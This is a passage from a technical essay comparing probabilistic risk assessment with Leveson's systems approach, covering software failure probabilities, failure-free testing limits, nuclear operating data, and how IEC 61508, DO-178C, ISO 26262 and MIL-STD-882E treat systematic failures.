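Paté-Cornell argues that verbal risk assessments mix facts with the feelings and preferences of experts and managers. An engineer who calls a risk "small" may mean that the accident is rare, that it would do little damage, or that the project is worth it. She adds that verbal assessments do not systematically treat events that depend on one another. She wants analysts to state probabilities and losses, and to leave the attitude to risk to the decision-maker. She accepts words when the response is obvious or in an emergency. Her argument is strong against risk matrices, which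 Leveson also rejects. It is weaker against STPA, whose users do not rate likelihood in words or numbers. It regains force when the budget cannot cover every safety constraint and somebody has to choose among them.

### The exchange with Crawford

Jack Crawford, who had spent 17 years assessing the safety of weapons in Britain and Australia, made a case similar to Leveson's in the *Journal of System Safety* in 2001. He complained that PRA ignores management, as well as accidents in which everything works as designed, and that its predictions can be wildly wrong. One design team predicted about nine mechanical failures per billion operating hours for an electromechanical device. When four of the devices were tested, two failed in less than an hour of total running time, in two ways that nobody had analysed.

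Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), in *From Our Readers*, conceded that most PRAs cover only whether a system runs, not whether it does its job. An air conditioner can run and still fail to cool a control room. They replied that analysts can model such functional failures, and do so in many nuclear PRAs. For example, analysts calculate the forces on a valve closing against the pressure and flow of an accident. They added that analysts should say when a PRA leaves out functional failures, and that relying on a PRA after its assumptions have stopped being true is misuse. They also conceded that PRAs generally do not model management explicitly, though failure data from a particular plant reflect its management indirectly.

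This reply works when engineers have correctly stated what the system must do. But the US Navy's software met its requirements when it substituted a live missile for the dummy, so an analyst comparing its performance with those requirements would have found no functional failure. Blaming the user for an outdated assumption does not help either when everyone still believed it, as at Moerdijk.

Vesely and colleagues had a stronger argument when they warned that a single failure is too little evidence for conclusions about causes. Crawford had cited the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight after its chance of success was estimated at 98.5%, but an event with a 1.5% chance sometimes happens. That argument does not explain the electromechanical device's failures, because at the predicted rate the chance of two within an hour was less than one in a quadrillion. Vesely and colleagues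 asked for uncertainty ranges, which are often a factor of 10 or more where knowledge has gaps, but a range of that size would not have covered this error.

### Running the model backwards

Youngblood and Dezfuli suggest a use of PRA that doesn't require anyone to believe the total. The engineer starts from a risk target and asks how reliable each part would have to be to meet it. The hypothetical tank in the first section burst 1.4 times per million years. An owner who wanted no more than one burst per million years could cut the relief valve's failures from 10 to 7 per 1,000 demands, or cut the shared cooling valve's failures from one per 1,000 demands to one per 2,000.

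The owner would then ask what it takes to achieve and confirm either figure. About 430 tests of the relief valve without a failure would support its figure with 95% confidence, whereas the cooling valve would need about 6,000. Choosing the relief valve therefore commits the owner to a programme of design, testing and maintenance. Youngblood and Dezfuli regard every low failure probability as an engineering accomplishment that somebody has to deliver. The total cannot be confirmed by experience, because that would take about 3 million years of operation without a burst.

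This resembles STPA in that it ends in requirements on the design. Youngblood and Dezfuli also concede that analysts cannot list and model unknown unknowns, so a PRA total is at best a rough limit on how reliable the system will be once it has matured. But they disagree with Leveson about worst-case analysis, which in their experience leads engineers to add too much margin in some places and to overlook problems that do not arise in the worst case. Because they give no examples, the second criticism is hard to apply to STPA, where analysts examine many ordinary contexts for each control action.

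### The knowledge behind the number

A probability of one in a million looks the same whether it rests on decades of records or on a guess. This matters little to someone who assesses a risk and decides alone, but Flage and colleagues point out that analysts usually work for somebody else, such as a politician choosing between safety measures, who cannot see what the number rests on. They therefore want analysts to report both the probability and the background knowledge *K* that supports it, and they write the probability of an event A as P(A | K). Knowledge is strong when analysts have reliable models, plenty of relevant data and agreement among experts, and so need only weak assumptions.

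At Moerdijk, an analyst following this advice would have reported a very low probability of a runaway reaction and noted that the estimate rested on tests of the original catalyst. That note might have prompted a reader to ask whether the catalyst had changed, which the probability alone would not have done.

Some statisticians hold that "probability is perfect" and that the only problem is getting good probabilities from people. Flage and colleagues reject this as a general rule and consider intervals as one alternative. Suppose experts agree that the probability of an explosion is 0.01 if the valve indicator has the wiring flaw and 0.0001 if it doesn't, but one thinks the flaw impossible and another gives it a 10% chance. The analyst can report that the probability of an explosion lies between 0.0001 and about 0.0011. If nobody will commit to any figure for the flaw, the range widens to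 between 0.0001 and 0.01, which is honest but not very useful. Flage and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it no easier to agree on two limits than on one number.

Two of the same researchers have assessed STAMP directly. Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) examined it alongside the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), another systems approach to accidents, in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*. They concluded that both methods may reduce the potential for surprises by helping analysts understand the system and its risks better, but that both need supplementing with other approaches before they can adequately support decisions. In the first conclusion, they concede much of what Leveson claims for STPA. The need for a supplement is compatible with her position only if the supplement does not have to be a probability. Analysts could, for example, attach a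 note on the strength of knowledge to a list of loss scenarios as easily as to a number.

A decision-maker who reads "one in a million, on weak knowledge" knows to distrust the figure but still doesn't know how much to distrust it.

### A margin for what the analysts missed

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, NASA researchers Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to quantify that distrust by looking at how earlier systems had performed.

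For launch vehicles introduced between 1957 and 1999, they found that about 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. They attributed most of the improvement to engineers discovering and removing causes of failure that nobody had known about or taken seriously enough. For the space shuttle, they compared two versions of a late PRA, one with the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents and one without. In the version with those lessons, the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time.

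The figure for nuclear power was similar. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, three accidents with core melting had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, roughly four times the predicted rate. Of the three, Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known kind of risk. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, a factor the Reactor Safety Study had not included.

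They used such cases to suggest ratios of unknown and underappreciated risk to calculated risk. If the ratio is 4, the true risk is five times the calculated risk. A new spacecraft that may lose its crew at most once in 100 flights therefore needs a calculated risk of no more than one in 500.

| Circumstances | Ratio of missed to calculated risk | Calculated risk needed to meet a limit of 1 in 100 |
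|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with the failure rate now steady | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | about 1 | 1 in 200 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost | about 2 | 1 in 300 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | about 4 | 1 in 500 |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

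The risk analysts concede more to Leveson here than anywhere else in their case. In the fourth row, the PRA accounts for only a fifth of the real risk. The size of the correction depends on management priorities and time pressure, which she accuses analysts of ignoring.

The ratios are rough. Most of the launch vehicles had no PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the missed risk from how failure rates fell over time, and they acknowledge that different methods give significantly different initial rates. The rows are based on the histories of four launcher programmes, with the reactor record as a loose check on one row.

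Designers also cannot tell from a margin where the missing flaw is. A team that has to bring its calculated risk down to one in 500 might do so by adding redundancy to parts that were never going to cause the accident. Leveson and Thomas claim that engineers using STPA can find unknown unknowns early in development and remove them. If so, projects that use STPA should need a smaller margin. Analysts cannot test this against the launch records, because the records end in 1999, before Leveson published STAMP.

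## Whether software and design flaws can be given a probability

Leveson and the supporters of quantification clashed directly over software in the mid-1990s, when she sat on a National Research Council committee that reviewed digital controls for nuclear plants. The council is an advisory body separate from the NRC. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), the committee concluded that analysts can obtain bounded estimates of software failure probability from valid random testing and expert judgement. A bounded estimate is an upper limit, such as "no more than one failure in 1,000 demands" (occasions when the system has to act). The committee saw little difference between these estimates and the ones analysts already make for other rare events.

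Leveson did not agree, according to a footnote that gives no reasons. The committee recorded no dissent from her on a related conclusion, that including software failures in a PRA is better than ignoring them. The committee counted every software fault as a design fault, so much of the argument also applies to design flaws like the miswired valve indicator.

### Three ways to treat the software

The committee thought an analyst had three options: estimate a failure probability from the best available data and tests, assume that the software never fails or always fails, or give up PRA for nuclear plants. It considered the third option impractical.

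Many analysts who were reluctant to give software a probability of failure left it out of the fault tree. The committee pointed out that this amounts to assuming that software never fails. General Electric's analysts left it out for one reactor design, arguing that quality assurance had dealt with the problem. Westinghouse's analysts gave figures for their AP600 reactor: 1.1 failures per 100,000 demands for any one software module, and 1.2 per million for a failure across all types of module.

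The hypothetical tank in the first section shows how much the choice matters. Suppose one program starts both emergency cooling pumps and the relief valve is purely mechanical.

| Assumption about the program | Probability that emergency cooling fails | Bursts per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails (left out of the fault tree) | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
| Fails at most once in 1,000 demands | at most 0.0024 | at most 2.4 |
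| Always fails | 1 | 1,000 |

An owner who assumes that the program always fails cannot count the pumps as protection and has to add a safeguard that works without the program, which is cautious but may be expensive. The owner can also work out how reliable the program needs to be. If 10 bursts per million years are acceptable, emergency cooling may fail in 1% of demands, which leaves about 0.86% for failures of the program. That requirement is modest, but somebody still has to show that the program meets it.

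### A fixed flaw and a chance trigger

Some software engineers reject the idea of a software failure probability. The National Research Council committee described two versions of this view. In one, software does not fail, because nothing in it physically changes when it produces a wrong result. In the other, a program either works or doesn't, so its reliability is one or zero. Leveson similarly claims that design errors are not stochastic.

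The usual reply is that the flaw is fixed but chance determines when something triggers it. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience* (Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, 2006), written at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the NRC, argues that the conditions that activate a dormant fault occur at random, so analysts can model the failure with a rate. Suppose the tank's program fails whenever a demand arrives while the temperature sensor is resetting, which happens in one demand in 2,000. Although the program is deterministic, its probability of failure per demand is 0.0005.

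That probability applies to the program only in a particular setting. At another plant, where the sensor never resets during operation, the same flaw would never cause a failure. Analysts therefore need to know the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. The Ariane 5 rocket's navigation software had worked under the profile of the earlier Ariane 4, but the new rocket's greater sideways acceleration produced a value too large for the program to handle, and both navigation units shut down.

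This reply refutes the claim that software failures have no probability, but it doesn't cover every flaw. Chu and colleagues found software that had been producing wrong results since the day it entered service, sometimes for years before anyone noticed. Normal operation triggered the errors, so chance played no part. Before the discovery, the only uncertainty was whether the flaw existed, and the probability of that can't be estimated from the randomness of the inputs.

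An analyst can't get the probability of failure from past failures either. Chu and colleagues write that a rate calculated from them would describe a historical event that will probably never happen again, presumably because engineers correct the faults they find. The analyst needs evidence about the current program.

### What failure-free tests can show

Random tests can provide that evidence if the program passes all of them. Suppose it fails with an unknown probability *p* on each demand, independently of the other demands. The chance that it handles *n* demands in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that *p* is below a given limit, a tester needs so many demands that a program exactly at the limit would survive them all no more than 1% of the time:

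(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

For a limit of 0.001, *n* is 4,603 tests. If each test takes ten minutes, one test rig can finish in about a month. The tester doesn't have to know how carefully the programmers worked or how many faults remain. The tank's owner, whose program is allowed to fail in up to 0.86% of demands, needs about 530 tests.

A single failure ends the series. As the National Research Council committee noted, engineers would then correct the program and start testing again. Even a program that fails once in 10,000 demands, which is ten times better than the limit of one in 1,000, has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 tests.

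The committee was right about simple protection systems with modest targets, and Leveson's dissent is hard to defend in those cases, provided that the tests resemble real demands and the tester can recognise a wrong response. Both conditions are harder to meet than one would expect from the arithmetic.

### One failure in a billion hours

The tests also become impractical as the target gets stricter. For one failure in 100,000 demands, the same test rig would need almost nine years. In aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Confirming with 99% confidence that software meets this limit would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is about 525,000 years on one computer or 525 years on a thousand running side by side.

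The committee acknowledged the difficulty and cited a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, whose title refers to "the infeasibility of quantifying" the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, wrote that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets them. Littlewood does not oppose assigning probabilities to software, and is one of the researchers the committee cited for the argument that chance enters through the inputs.

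Experience from many installations helps, but not enough. *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, by Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeldt and colleagues at Areva, reports 250 million operating hours without a failure of the operating system in a reactor protection system that Areva sells, which is used in more than 60 nuclear units. The operating system is the underlying software that runs the plant-specific programs. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of hours, or 12 failures per billion hours. The record is impressive, but that limit is still 12 times too high to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

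The figure also depends on an argument about the design. The Areva system repeats the same cycle of operations whatever is happening in the plant, so its makers maintain that an emergency puts no more stress on the operating system than normal operation does. If they are right, hours of normal operation are evidence of how the operating system would perform in an emergency. Even millions of those hours would be little evidence if the software behaved differently in an emergency.

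Testers can try to make up the shortfall with prior knowledge. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that a program is perfect and that it fails once in a million hours. Ten thousand hours of testing without a failure would barely change that belief, because the imperfect program would survive them 99% of the time. Averaged over the two possibilities, the expected failure rate would stay at about one in two million hours, 500 times the aviation limit. To get an average of one in a billion hours, the expert would have to begin 99.9% sure that the program was perfect. The figure would then come almost entirely from the expert's prior opinion rather than from the tests.

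### Expert judgement in place of tests

Enzinna and colleagues use expert opinion for the plant-specific programs. They start from the system's integrity level, a grade with a target range of failure probabilities, and choose a value within the range according to how complex the function is. In their early studies, they might assign one failure in 100,000 demands to a program that shuts the reactor down on high pressure, and two to a program that uses both pressure and temperature. This method assigns numbers consistently, but the range comes from a standard and reflects a belief about what good practice can achieve. Nobody has measured whether these programs achieve it.

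Other experts have tried to estimate how many faults a program contains and convert that number into a failure rate. A subcommittee advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was sceptical of one such proposal, because of the experts' possible biases and the difficulty of the conversion. A program with one fault that is triggered every day is far less reliable than a program with 100 faults that are each triggered once in a million years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development measures, such as the rate of finding defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

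Experts can also be honest about their doubts, but this weakens the claim considerably. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain necessary and start from the premise that some uncertainty is inevitable. Consider an expert who is 99% sure that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 demands and can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the program fails every time if the expert is wrong:

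P(failure) ≤ 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The cautious estimate is one failure in 100 demands, 1,000 times the expert's original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the expert has misunderstood something, so a stricter claim about the failure rate would barely lower it. The expert would need a better reason for confidence, such as a mathematical proof about the program.

### Tests that share the designers' mistake

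Tests have a similar weakness, because they limit the failure probability only for demands like the ones tested. If a share *u* of real demands is unlike anything in the tests, the program might fail on all of them:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − u) × p + u

With *p* at 0.001 and *u* at 0.01, the upper limit rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. A tester who wants to claim one failure in 1,000 demands must therefore know that the tests leave out far fewer than one real demand in 1,000. Establishing this takes knowledge of the plant and of everything that might happen to it, which more tests of the same kind cannot provide.

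Testing software against its specification also doesn't check whether the requirements are right, and Leveson thinks mistaken requirements cause almost all software-related accidents. Mars Polar Lander crashed on its only landing, although its software met its specification. The software could therefore have passed a million tests against that specification, and the formula would have given a failure probability below five in a million.

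Whether the objection succeeds depends on how testers decide that a program has passed. A simulation of the whole descent, in which the legs unfold and disturb the sensors, would have ended in a crash regardless of what the specification required. Engineers knew about the false signal, so they could have included it in the simulation. At Moerdijk, however, everyone was mistaken about the catalyst, so a simulation would have been built on the same mistake and shown a safe restart.

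Researchers from Brookhaven told the subcommittee advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission how they had tested the software of a research reactor's control system against simulated accidents. They took the test conditions from the accident scenarios in a PRA, and their simulation included the effects of failed sensors. These tests are much more like real demands than tests written from a specification, but they will omit any scenario that the PRA's analysts overlooked.

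Records from nuclear plants support a weaker version of Leveson's claim about requirements. Chu and colleagues classified 45 reports of software failures at American plants from 1996 to 2005. Requirements errors caused 16 of the failures, more than any other cause but well short of "almost all". They were also the most important cause in a second set of 48 mostly severe events, but the researchers chose these events subjectively and drew them largely from other industries. The figures do not refute Leveson, because most of the 45 failures had little effect on safety and accidents may have different causes. But they show that testing against the specification alone would miss a large class of failures.

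Another 12 of the 45 failures arose in operation and maintenance, mostly because someone introduced a fault while modifying working software. Enzinna and colleagues cite a similar figure, about 36%, for digital control systems generally. A series of failure-free tests applies only to the version tested. After a change, engineers must repeat the tests or argue that the change could not have affected the result, and that argument again relies on judgement.

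### What the operating records contain

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a study of whether records from working plants could supply better numbers. Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho National Laboratory searched two databases. One holds the reports that plants must send to the regulator about significant events. The other belongs to the industry and includes problems that are more routine.

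| | Reports to the regulator, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the initial set | 1,580 | 2,104 |
| Digital failures identified | 43 | 636 (preliminary) |
| Involving hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Involving software | 20 | 178 |

In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software and so appear in both rows.

Failures of digital systems caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns between 2016 and 2023. Their share of all reports to the regulator rose from 1.4% to 5.6%, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital failures rose only from five to eight, which is weaker evidence of a growing problem than the fourfold rise in their share.

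Of the 43 failures reported to the regulator, Liu and Ma attributed only five to ageing, wear or another internal fault in a component. The rest, including many of the hardware failures, came mainly from design, settings, procedures and human error. An earlier NRC review of 79 digital failures from 1990 to 1993 found nine random component failures and 30 software errors. Leveson is right that an analysis confined to random hardware failure would miss most failures in these systems. The same figures support the committee's warning against leaving software out.

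Counts of software failures do not give a failure probability without a record of how much the software was used. Twenty failures in 100,000 demands (occasions when the software was needed) would mean one failure in 5,000, but in 10 million demands they would mean one in 500,000. The industry database does not record demands or running hours for software, and it does not list software as a separate device. Analysts could use the running hours of the hardware linked to each failure, but this would leave out the devices that never failed and make the software look less reliable than it is.

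Other gaps in the data could make software look more reliable than it is. Liu and Ma found events by searching for keywords and categories, which misses reports that use different words, and plants may not report everything. In 31 of the 45 failures that Chu and colleagues classified, the software kept running and gave wrong results that were not evident. Any such failures that remain undiscovered are in no database. Even among known failures in the industry records, the cause was unknown in 61% of the software cases and 89% of the hardware cases.

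*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) concludes that the data can help analysts decide which failures to put in a PRA but are not yet good enough for routine estimates of reliability. In the meantime, analysts use probabilities from other sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study lists some of these probabilities, including a generic Nordic value for cases without data and the result of an Idaho case study on a reactor shutdown system. The table compares them with the Westinghouse and Areva figures and shows how many failure-free tests would confirm each one with 99% confidence.

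| Software | Failure probability per demand | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown system, Idaho case study | 0.000187 | about 25,000 |
| Generic Nordic value | 0.0001 | about 46,000 |
| One AP600 module | 0.000011 | about 420,000 |
| Simple shutdown function, Areva example | 0.00001 | about 460,000 |
| All types of AP600 module together | 0.0000012 | about 3.8 million |

The figures describe different systems and different failures, so they need not agree. But confirming even the least demanding figure would take more than five times as many tests as confirming the limit of one in 1,000. Liu and Ma considered the Idaho study unsuitable for licensing decisions because it relied on assumed data.

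The old disagreement also continues among practitioners. Liu and Ma cite a 2024 paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. According to that paper, engineers generally agree that nobody can quantify the probability of a systematic error, but risk analysts are willing to estimate it from data, models or expert judgement. Liu and Ma write that software "cannot be assigned a meaningful failure rate in the same way" as hardware, but they plan to estimate the reliability of digital systems much as the NRC does for pumps and valves, once plants record how long each device runs and how often it has to act.

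Those records would show how often a class of systems fails, such as digital shutdown systems in their first five years, but not whether a particular new program contains a flaw. An analyst could still use that failure rate as a starting probability for the new program and revise it as the program passes realistic tests. The resulting estimate would be better supported than a target taken from a standard.

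## How safety standards handle systematic failures without probabilities

Engineers need to get products approved while this dispute continues, and the standards they follow adopt a compromise. For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a failure rate and compare it with a limit. For systematic failures, which include every software fault, they usually follow development practices that become stricter as the possible harm gets worse, rather than calculating a rate.

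### IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the most general of these standards. It covers electrical and programmable equipment that carries out safety functions. Its second edition, from 2010, is still current. Voting on a third closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

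Engineers first analyse the hazards and decide how far each safety function must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* presents the numerical bands for the SILs as measures of random hardware failure only.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in constant use |
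|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Without emergency cooling, the hypothetical tank would burst about 1,000 times per million years. An owner who accepts five bursts per million years needs emergency cooling that fails in at most 0.5% of demands, which is in the SIL 2 band.

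The engineers then calculate whether the hardware is good enough. Safety equipment often sits idle, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate λ and engineers test the part at intervals of T, the average chance that it is out of action when needed is:

P(failure on demand) ≈ λT / 2

A cooling valve that develops 0.23 hidden faults per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has a failure probability of about 0.001. Testing it twice a year would halve that. With this valve and the two pumps, emergency cooling fails in 0.14% of demands, well within the owner's limit.

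ABB, which supplies safety equipment, lists two conditions for claiming the level besides the calculation: architectural constraints and systematic capability. The architectural constraints cap the level that engineers can claim for a part without a backup. If fewer than 60% of the valve's failures are harmless or detected automatically, the standard's usual rule allows a single valve to support only SIL 1, whatever the calculation gives. To claim a higher level, the owner would have to improve the valve or add a second one. The cap limits the damage if the failure data understate how often parts fail.

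Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for how well the developers have guarded against systematic failures. The program that starts the tank's pumps would need grade 2. Developers usually earn a grade by following the practices that the standard lists for it, though they can also rely on evidence from previous use. According to Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, for each grade the standard recommends a technique, highly recommends it, advises against it or is neutral. For example, tests that exercise every branch of a program are recommended for grades 1 and 2 and highly recommended for grades 3 and 4. Developers who skip a highly recommended technique must justify the decision to an assessor.

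The standard treats the two kinds of failure differently because, according to its definitions, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but can't do so for systematic failures, since the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. This supports Leveson's claim that nobody can estimate such probabilities, but not her claim that they don't exist. However, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing when engineers validate software at SIL 4, and an optional annex lists 460,000 demands without a failure as the requirement for supporting that level with 99% confidence.

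Because the numbering is shared, someone who hears that a program is "SIL 2 software" may conclude that it fails less than once in 100 demands, although its developers have only shown that they followed the practices for that level. Graydon notes that people use these levels both for the confidence a system needs and for the confidence its evidence provides. IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability among the changes in the third edition. This distinction casts doubt on the connection between integrity level and failure probability, which Areva's analysts relied on when they took failure probabilities for reactor software from the range attached to its integrity level.

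### Civil aviation

Aviation regulators classify failures by their worst possible effect and set limits accordingly. This classification also determines the software level, unless independent protection in the design justifies a lower one.

| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
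| Minor | usually no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | none | E |

ARP4754B, a 2023 guideline from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Developers assess what would happen if each function failed, assign assurance levels and write the requirements. They must validate the requirements, checking that they are correct and complete, before verifying that the product meets them. Aviation guidance uses this process for development errors because engineers have no suitable numerical method for characterising them.

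The software then comes under DO-178C, a standard from the aviation body RTCA. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level C, their tests must run every statement in the program. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Under DO-178C, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", and safety analysts cannot use rates based on levels in the way they use hardware rates. The reason, quoted in the previous section, is that methods for predicting reliability from development measures did not give trustworthy results. An analyst who writes one in a billion beside "Level A software" in a fault tree is therefore making up a failure rate that the standard does not provide.

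### Road vehicles and military systems

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D. Engineers assess each hazard as if the vehicle had no internal safety mechanisms. They rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the vehicle is in the relevant driving situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Losing all braking at motorway speed gets the highest rating on all three, so it is assigned level D. Level D requires that dangerous random hardware failures occur less than once per 100 million hours, and that developers follow the strictest set of software practices.

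The second of those ratings is a rough probability, but it describes traffic and roads instead of faults in the vehicle. ISO 26262 defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from its cause and that only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures can eliminate. That definition is closer to Leveson's claim that design errors are not stochastic, and the same reply about chance triggers applies to it.

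The US Department of Defense reached a similar compromise after trying several approaches in its safety standard, MIL-STD-882. According to Leveson's summary, the 1969 and 1977 editions covered only hardware, the 1984 edition introduced special tasks for analysing software hazards, and the 1993 edition merged them with the hardware tasks. The National Research Council committee noted that developers using the 1993 edition assessed hazards and then eliminated or controlled them, rather than grading software by criticality. In 2012, the department replaced software hazard analysis with "level of rigor", which the standard defines by "the depth and breadth of software analysis and verification activities" (quoted in Whitford, *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, 2015).

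That edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, calls it "difficult at best" to determine the probability that a single software function will fail, and rules out basing the probability on historical data. Developers instead rate software by the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has. A program that can release a weapon without human action is more critical than one that only advises an operator. According to LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, the rating places software at one of five criticality levels, and more critical software requires more demanding tasks. At level 1, the most critical, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing, while level 4 requires only safety testing.

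If the team leaves the level 1 tasks unfinished, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high. Unfinished level 4 tasks count as a low risk. The developers are using the work they did as evidence of how dangerous the software is, without estimating a probability.

### What the final claim says about a set of brakes

Accidental braking late in an aircraft's take-off can be catastrophic, because once the aircraft passes a speed called V1, the crew can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* quotes a typical numerical requirement that unintended braking of all the wheels after V1 must occur in fewer than five flights per billion.

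Suppose a hardware fault makes the brake controller send a false command after V1 once in 100,000 flights. An independent monitor should block the command, but a hardware fault disables it on one flight in 10,000. The calculated probability per flight is:

P(hardware) = 0.00001 × 0.0001 = 0.000000001

The software for the controller and the monitor is Level A, and an assessor agrees that the developers have met every objective. The manufacturer can now claim that random hardware faults will cause unintended braking about once in a billion flights, comfortably below the limit, and that the developers built the software with the most demanding practices in DO-178C.

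Neither statement shows that unintended braking from all causes will stay below the limit. If systematic failures cause it with probability *s* per flight, the total is roughly:

P(unintended braking) ≈ 0.000000001 + s

The brakes meet the original requirement only if *s* is below four in a billion, and nobody has measured *s*. Confirming that limit directly with 99% confidence would take about 1.15 billion flights without the event.

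A flaw in the requirements could make *s* much larger. Many autobrakes apply full braking if the thrust levers go to idle during the take-off roll, because this normally means the crew is abandoning the take-off. Suppose a fault in another system moves the levers to idle after V1 once in 10 million flights, and nobody has written a requirement for the brakes to ignore this. The brakes would then engage after V1 at 20 times the rate the limit allows, even though the hardware calculation is correct and the software is Level A and meets its specification.

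### Leveson's objection to rigour

Leveson calls the level of rigour for software "meaningless" because, as she argued about the Black Hawk assessment, rigorous programming cannot correct flawed or missing requirements. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she writes that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, and that none involved faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. In her view, mathematical proof of a program doesn't help either, because it can only show that two formal models are consistent.

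If she is right, assurance levels are a poor measure of risk. Suppose that 95% of a system's software-related risk comes from its requirements and 5% from coding errors. Moving from the least to the most rigorous coding practices could reduce that risk by at most 5%, although someone comparing the assurance levels would expect a much larger improvement.

Other specialists share part of this doubt. A 2007 report for the US National Academies concluded that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, discusses a challenge to the assumption that software built to a higher integrity level is less prone to critical failures. The alternative is to ask developers for evidence about the program itself rather than about how they made it.

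Leveson's record of accidents does not show that rigour is useless. If strict coding practices prevent most coding errors from causing accidents, the remaining accidents will come mainly from flawed requirements. The record would look the same if coding errors had never posed much risk, so it cannot be used to measure how much risk rigour removes.

Her description of the standards is also too narrow. ARP4754B requires developers to check the requirements for completeness, and MIL-STD-882E includes an analysis of the requirements at its top three criticality levels. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Squair, 2014) quotes a report in which her own group concluded that engineers still need DO-178C to verify that software meets the requirements, including those supported by STPA. The objection is strongest against a team that checks requirements only against each other and its own expectations,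 because such a check can miss the same things that the people who wrote the requirements missed.

### The record in service

The best evidence for assurance levels comes from aviation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, 27,012 commercial jets were in service by 2021, and developers had been using the software standard DO-178B or its successor for nearly 30 years. Investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software developed under either standard failing to implement its requirements correctly.

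This record is impressive. As a rough estimate, if all those jets had flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would have flown 2.4 billion hours. That is generous, because the fleet was once smaller. With no losses from coding errors in that time, the 99% upper limit on the rate of such losses is about two per billion hours for all of an aircraft's software together. This supports the approach as a whole, but the record covers many programs and versions, so it does not give a failure rate for a new one.

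The record also doesn't show that Level A software fails less often than Level C software. Engineers assign Level C to functions whose failure should not destroy an aircraft, so counting destroyed aircraft reveals little about how often Level C software fails. A fair comparison would need the number of faults and hours of use for similar programs at different levels. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) found the record comforting and surprising, but pointed out that nobody had published experimental data on whether the standard works. He worried that engineers who don't know why it works might stop doing something that matters.

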